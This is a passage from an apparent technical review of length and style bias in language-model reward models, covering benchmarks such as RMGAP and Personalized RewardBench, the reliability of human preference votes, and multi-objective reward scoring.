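The answer therefore depends on what the list includes. Suppose long answers are better only because they are more complete. Length is then spurious if the list includes completeness, since it adds no further information about quality, but relevant if the list omits completeness, since length stands in for it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may classify length as relevant for this reason, and that preference data alone can't fully reveal which features cause quality.

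Fein and colleagues set a more practical standard for their maths experiments. They allow scores to be related to length in general, but require that length make no difference when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. That goal is hard to dispute. Ignoring length between equally correct answers suits school maths, where a short solution can be complete, but it would be too strict for a travel guide, where two correct answers can differ greatly in how much they cover.

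### Three situations

Whether a preference for length or style is an error depends on whether the answers are equal in substance and whether the user has stated a preference. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives an example of stated preferences. One user needs a precise definition of armed robbery for legal documents, and another has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. A terse, formal answer suits the first user, and a long, chatty one suits the second.

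| Situation | Example | What a good reward model does | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal substance, no stated preference | One answer with and without bold type | Gives similar scores, or differs about as much as people do | Counterfactual pairs, with human judgements of the same pairs |
| Equal substance, stated preference | Formal and chatty accounts of armed robbery, for a legal document | Scores the formal account higher | Prompts that state different preferences |
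| Better style, worse substance | A longer answer about Schrödinger's cat that wrongly names entanglement | Scores the shorter, correct answer higher | Pairs that cross style with correctness |

Counterfactual pairs show how much style affects a reward model's score, but they can't show on their own that the effect is wrong. To show that, researchers also need to know what people think of the same two versions.

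A preference for style is more clearly illegitimate in RM-Bench's hard comparisons, because formatting doesn't make a false answer true. The same applies when an answer invents a detail about an image. But these comparisons don't show whether a mild preference for length or style is acceptable between two correct answers. A reward model could pass them all and still always choose the longer of two correct answers.

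Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from votes for the plainer answer. A vote doesn't show whether the longer answer was wrong or merely tiresome, so the dataset mixes the two cases.

### Do reward models follow a stated preference?

Zhou and Li built RMGAP to test this. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 prompts. Each response had its own style profile, which rated formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence on five levels. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four, and two paraphrases of that prompt.

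Each response is therefore right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three, so a reward model has to use the prompt to do better than chance. A model that always preferred the longest response, or always preferred the most formal one, would rank exactly half the pairs correctly and pick the best response a quarter of the time.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly, the highest of 24 model configurations, and picked the best of four responses 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model prompted to rank all four responses, picked the best one 49.3% of the time. RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on picking the best of four, about what random guessing would give, so it showed no sign of using the stated preference.

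Rewording the prompt often changed how the models ranked the four responses. The Skywork model gave the same ranking under all three phrasings in 58% of cases, and Qwen3-235B did so in 16%.

These results complicate the goal of removing style from the score. If the four responses have equal substance, a reward model that ignores style can do no better than chance. Resisting the influence of style and following requests about it also seem to be separate abilities. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores far higher than the Qwen version on RM-Bench's hard pairs but slightly lower on RMGAP, at 68.0%.

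The responses in RMGAP don't have exactly equal substance. Zhou and Li checked correctness directly for maths and code. For other tasks, they used language models to judge whether the four responses agreed in meaning, and people inspected a 20% sample. The tersest responses average 528 tokens and the most verbose 1,117, so the verbose ones almost certainly contain more information. Language models also wrote all the prompts, and preferences may be clearer in these than in prompts from real users.

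### When the preference is personal

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests individual users' preferences. It has 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that met these requirements and a rejected one that avoided them. People rated how well the responses met the requirements on a five-point scale, and the chosen responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9, compared with about 1.5 for the rejected ones.

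The most accurate model reached 75.9% in its best subject area. Ma and colleagues ran three checks to find out whether style could explain such results:

- **Shared wording.** The two responses in a pair overlap substantially in vocabulary, while the chosen response shares more words with the user's requirements.
- **Style-only classifiers.** One simple classifier saw only the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of". Another saw five measures, including length and punctuation. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy.
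- **Paraphrasing.** After a language model reworded every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

In the checks, a judge that saw the user's requirements was 98% to 99% accurate, so style can't fully explain the labels. But on arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, which is well above chance and close to what many reward models achieved. The smallest Skywork model scored 62.1%. The classifiers had the advantage of training on pairs from the benchmark, so this doesn't show that the reward models relied on style, though style may have helped them. Paraphrasing can't show whether it did, because it changes both responses.

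In the main results, the reward models weren't given the user's history or requirements. They could still do better than chance because personal requirements overlap with general ones, as Ma and colleagues explain, and because people also rated the chosen responses somewhat higher for general helpfulness. Errors on pairs where these general qualities don't favor the chosen response are hardly a bias, since the models had no information about what that user wanted. The requirements also mostly concern content, such as whether advice about a work problem covers talking to a supervisor, so the benchmark measures little about personal tastes in style.

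### Can human votes be the standard?

Human judgement is the only standard for pure presentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a structure bias as favouring lists even when prose is more suitable, and someone has to judge which is more suitable. If most readers find a list clearer, a researcher who dislikes lists has no grounds to say those readers are wrong.

Votes are much less reliable on substance. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency, and that annotators prefer more assertive answers. A voter who trusts a confident tone may choose a false answer. That vote then counts as evidence of quality, and style-control regression can't reliably correct for this.

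The preference for longer responses varies between data sets. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports no preference for longer responses in its feedback data. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, annotators usually chose the shorter answer when the longer one was meant to add nothing. People seem to judge length best when the answers differ in no other way.

It makes sense to judge correctness separately from preference. Experts, unit tests or a careful look at the image can show whether an answer is correct. Votes can then be used to choose between correct answers, though a stated request should override the average vote. This takes more work than collecting one overall preference per pair, and in some answers, such as advice or fiction, content and style can't be clearly separated.

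### Separate scores for correctness and verbosity

A multi-objective reward model, trained on grades for separate attributes, gives a response several scores, such as one for correctness and one for verbosity. A developer then chooses how to combine them, for example:

score = correctness + weight(x) × verbosity.

The weight on length can be negative when a user asks for a short answer, zero when length shouldn't matter, and positive when the user wants detail. A scalar reward model trained on overall preferences has no separate length weight to adjust.

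The setting is useful only if the correctness score tracks correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave to answers in RM-Bench. The correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. They overlapped heavily in maths and code, so a developer could set the weight on verbosity to zero in those domains and still have a model that can't find the mistake.

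Attribute grades are also scarcer than simple preferences, which can make the separate scores weak. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined an ordinary reward model with a separately trained multi-objective one. The combination helped in PPO training but did worse than the ordinary model alone in best-of-N selection. They got better results by training both kinds of score on one shared language model, adding the squared error of the attribute scores to the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

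This joint model's ordinary score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Learning to predict the attributes therefore seems to improve the model's internal representation, even if a developer never uses the attribute scores.

It isn't clear that joint training reduces style bias. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured success with a larger reward model trained on human preferences, which may itself favour certain styles. They also averaged the attribute grades with equal positive weights, so if a higher verbosity grade means a wordier answer, the average directly rewards wordiness.
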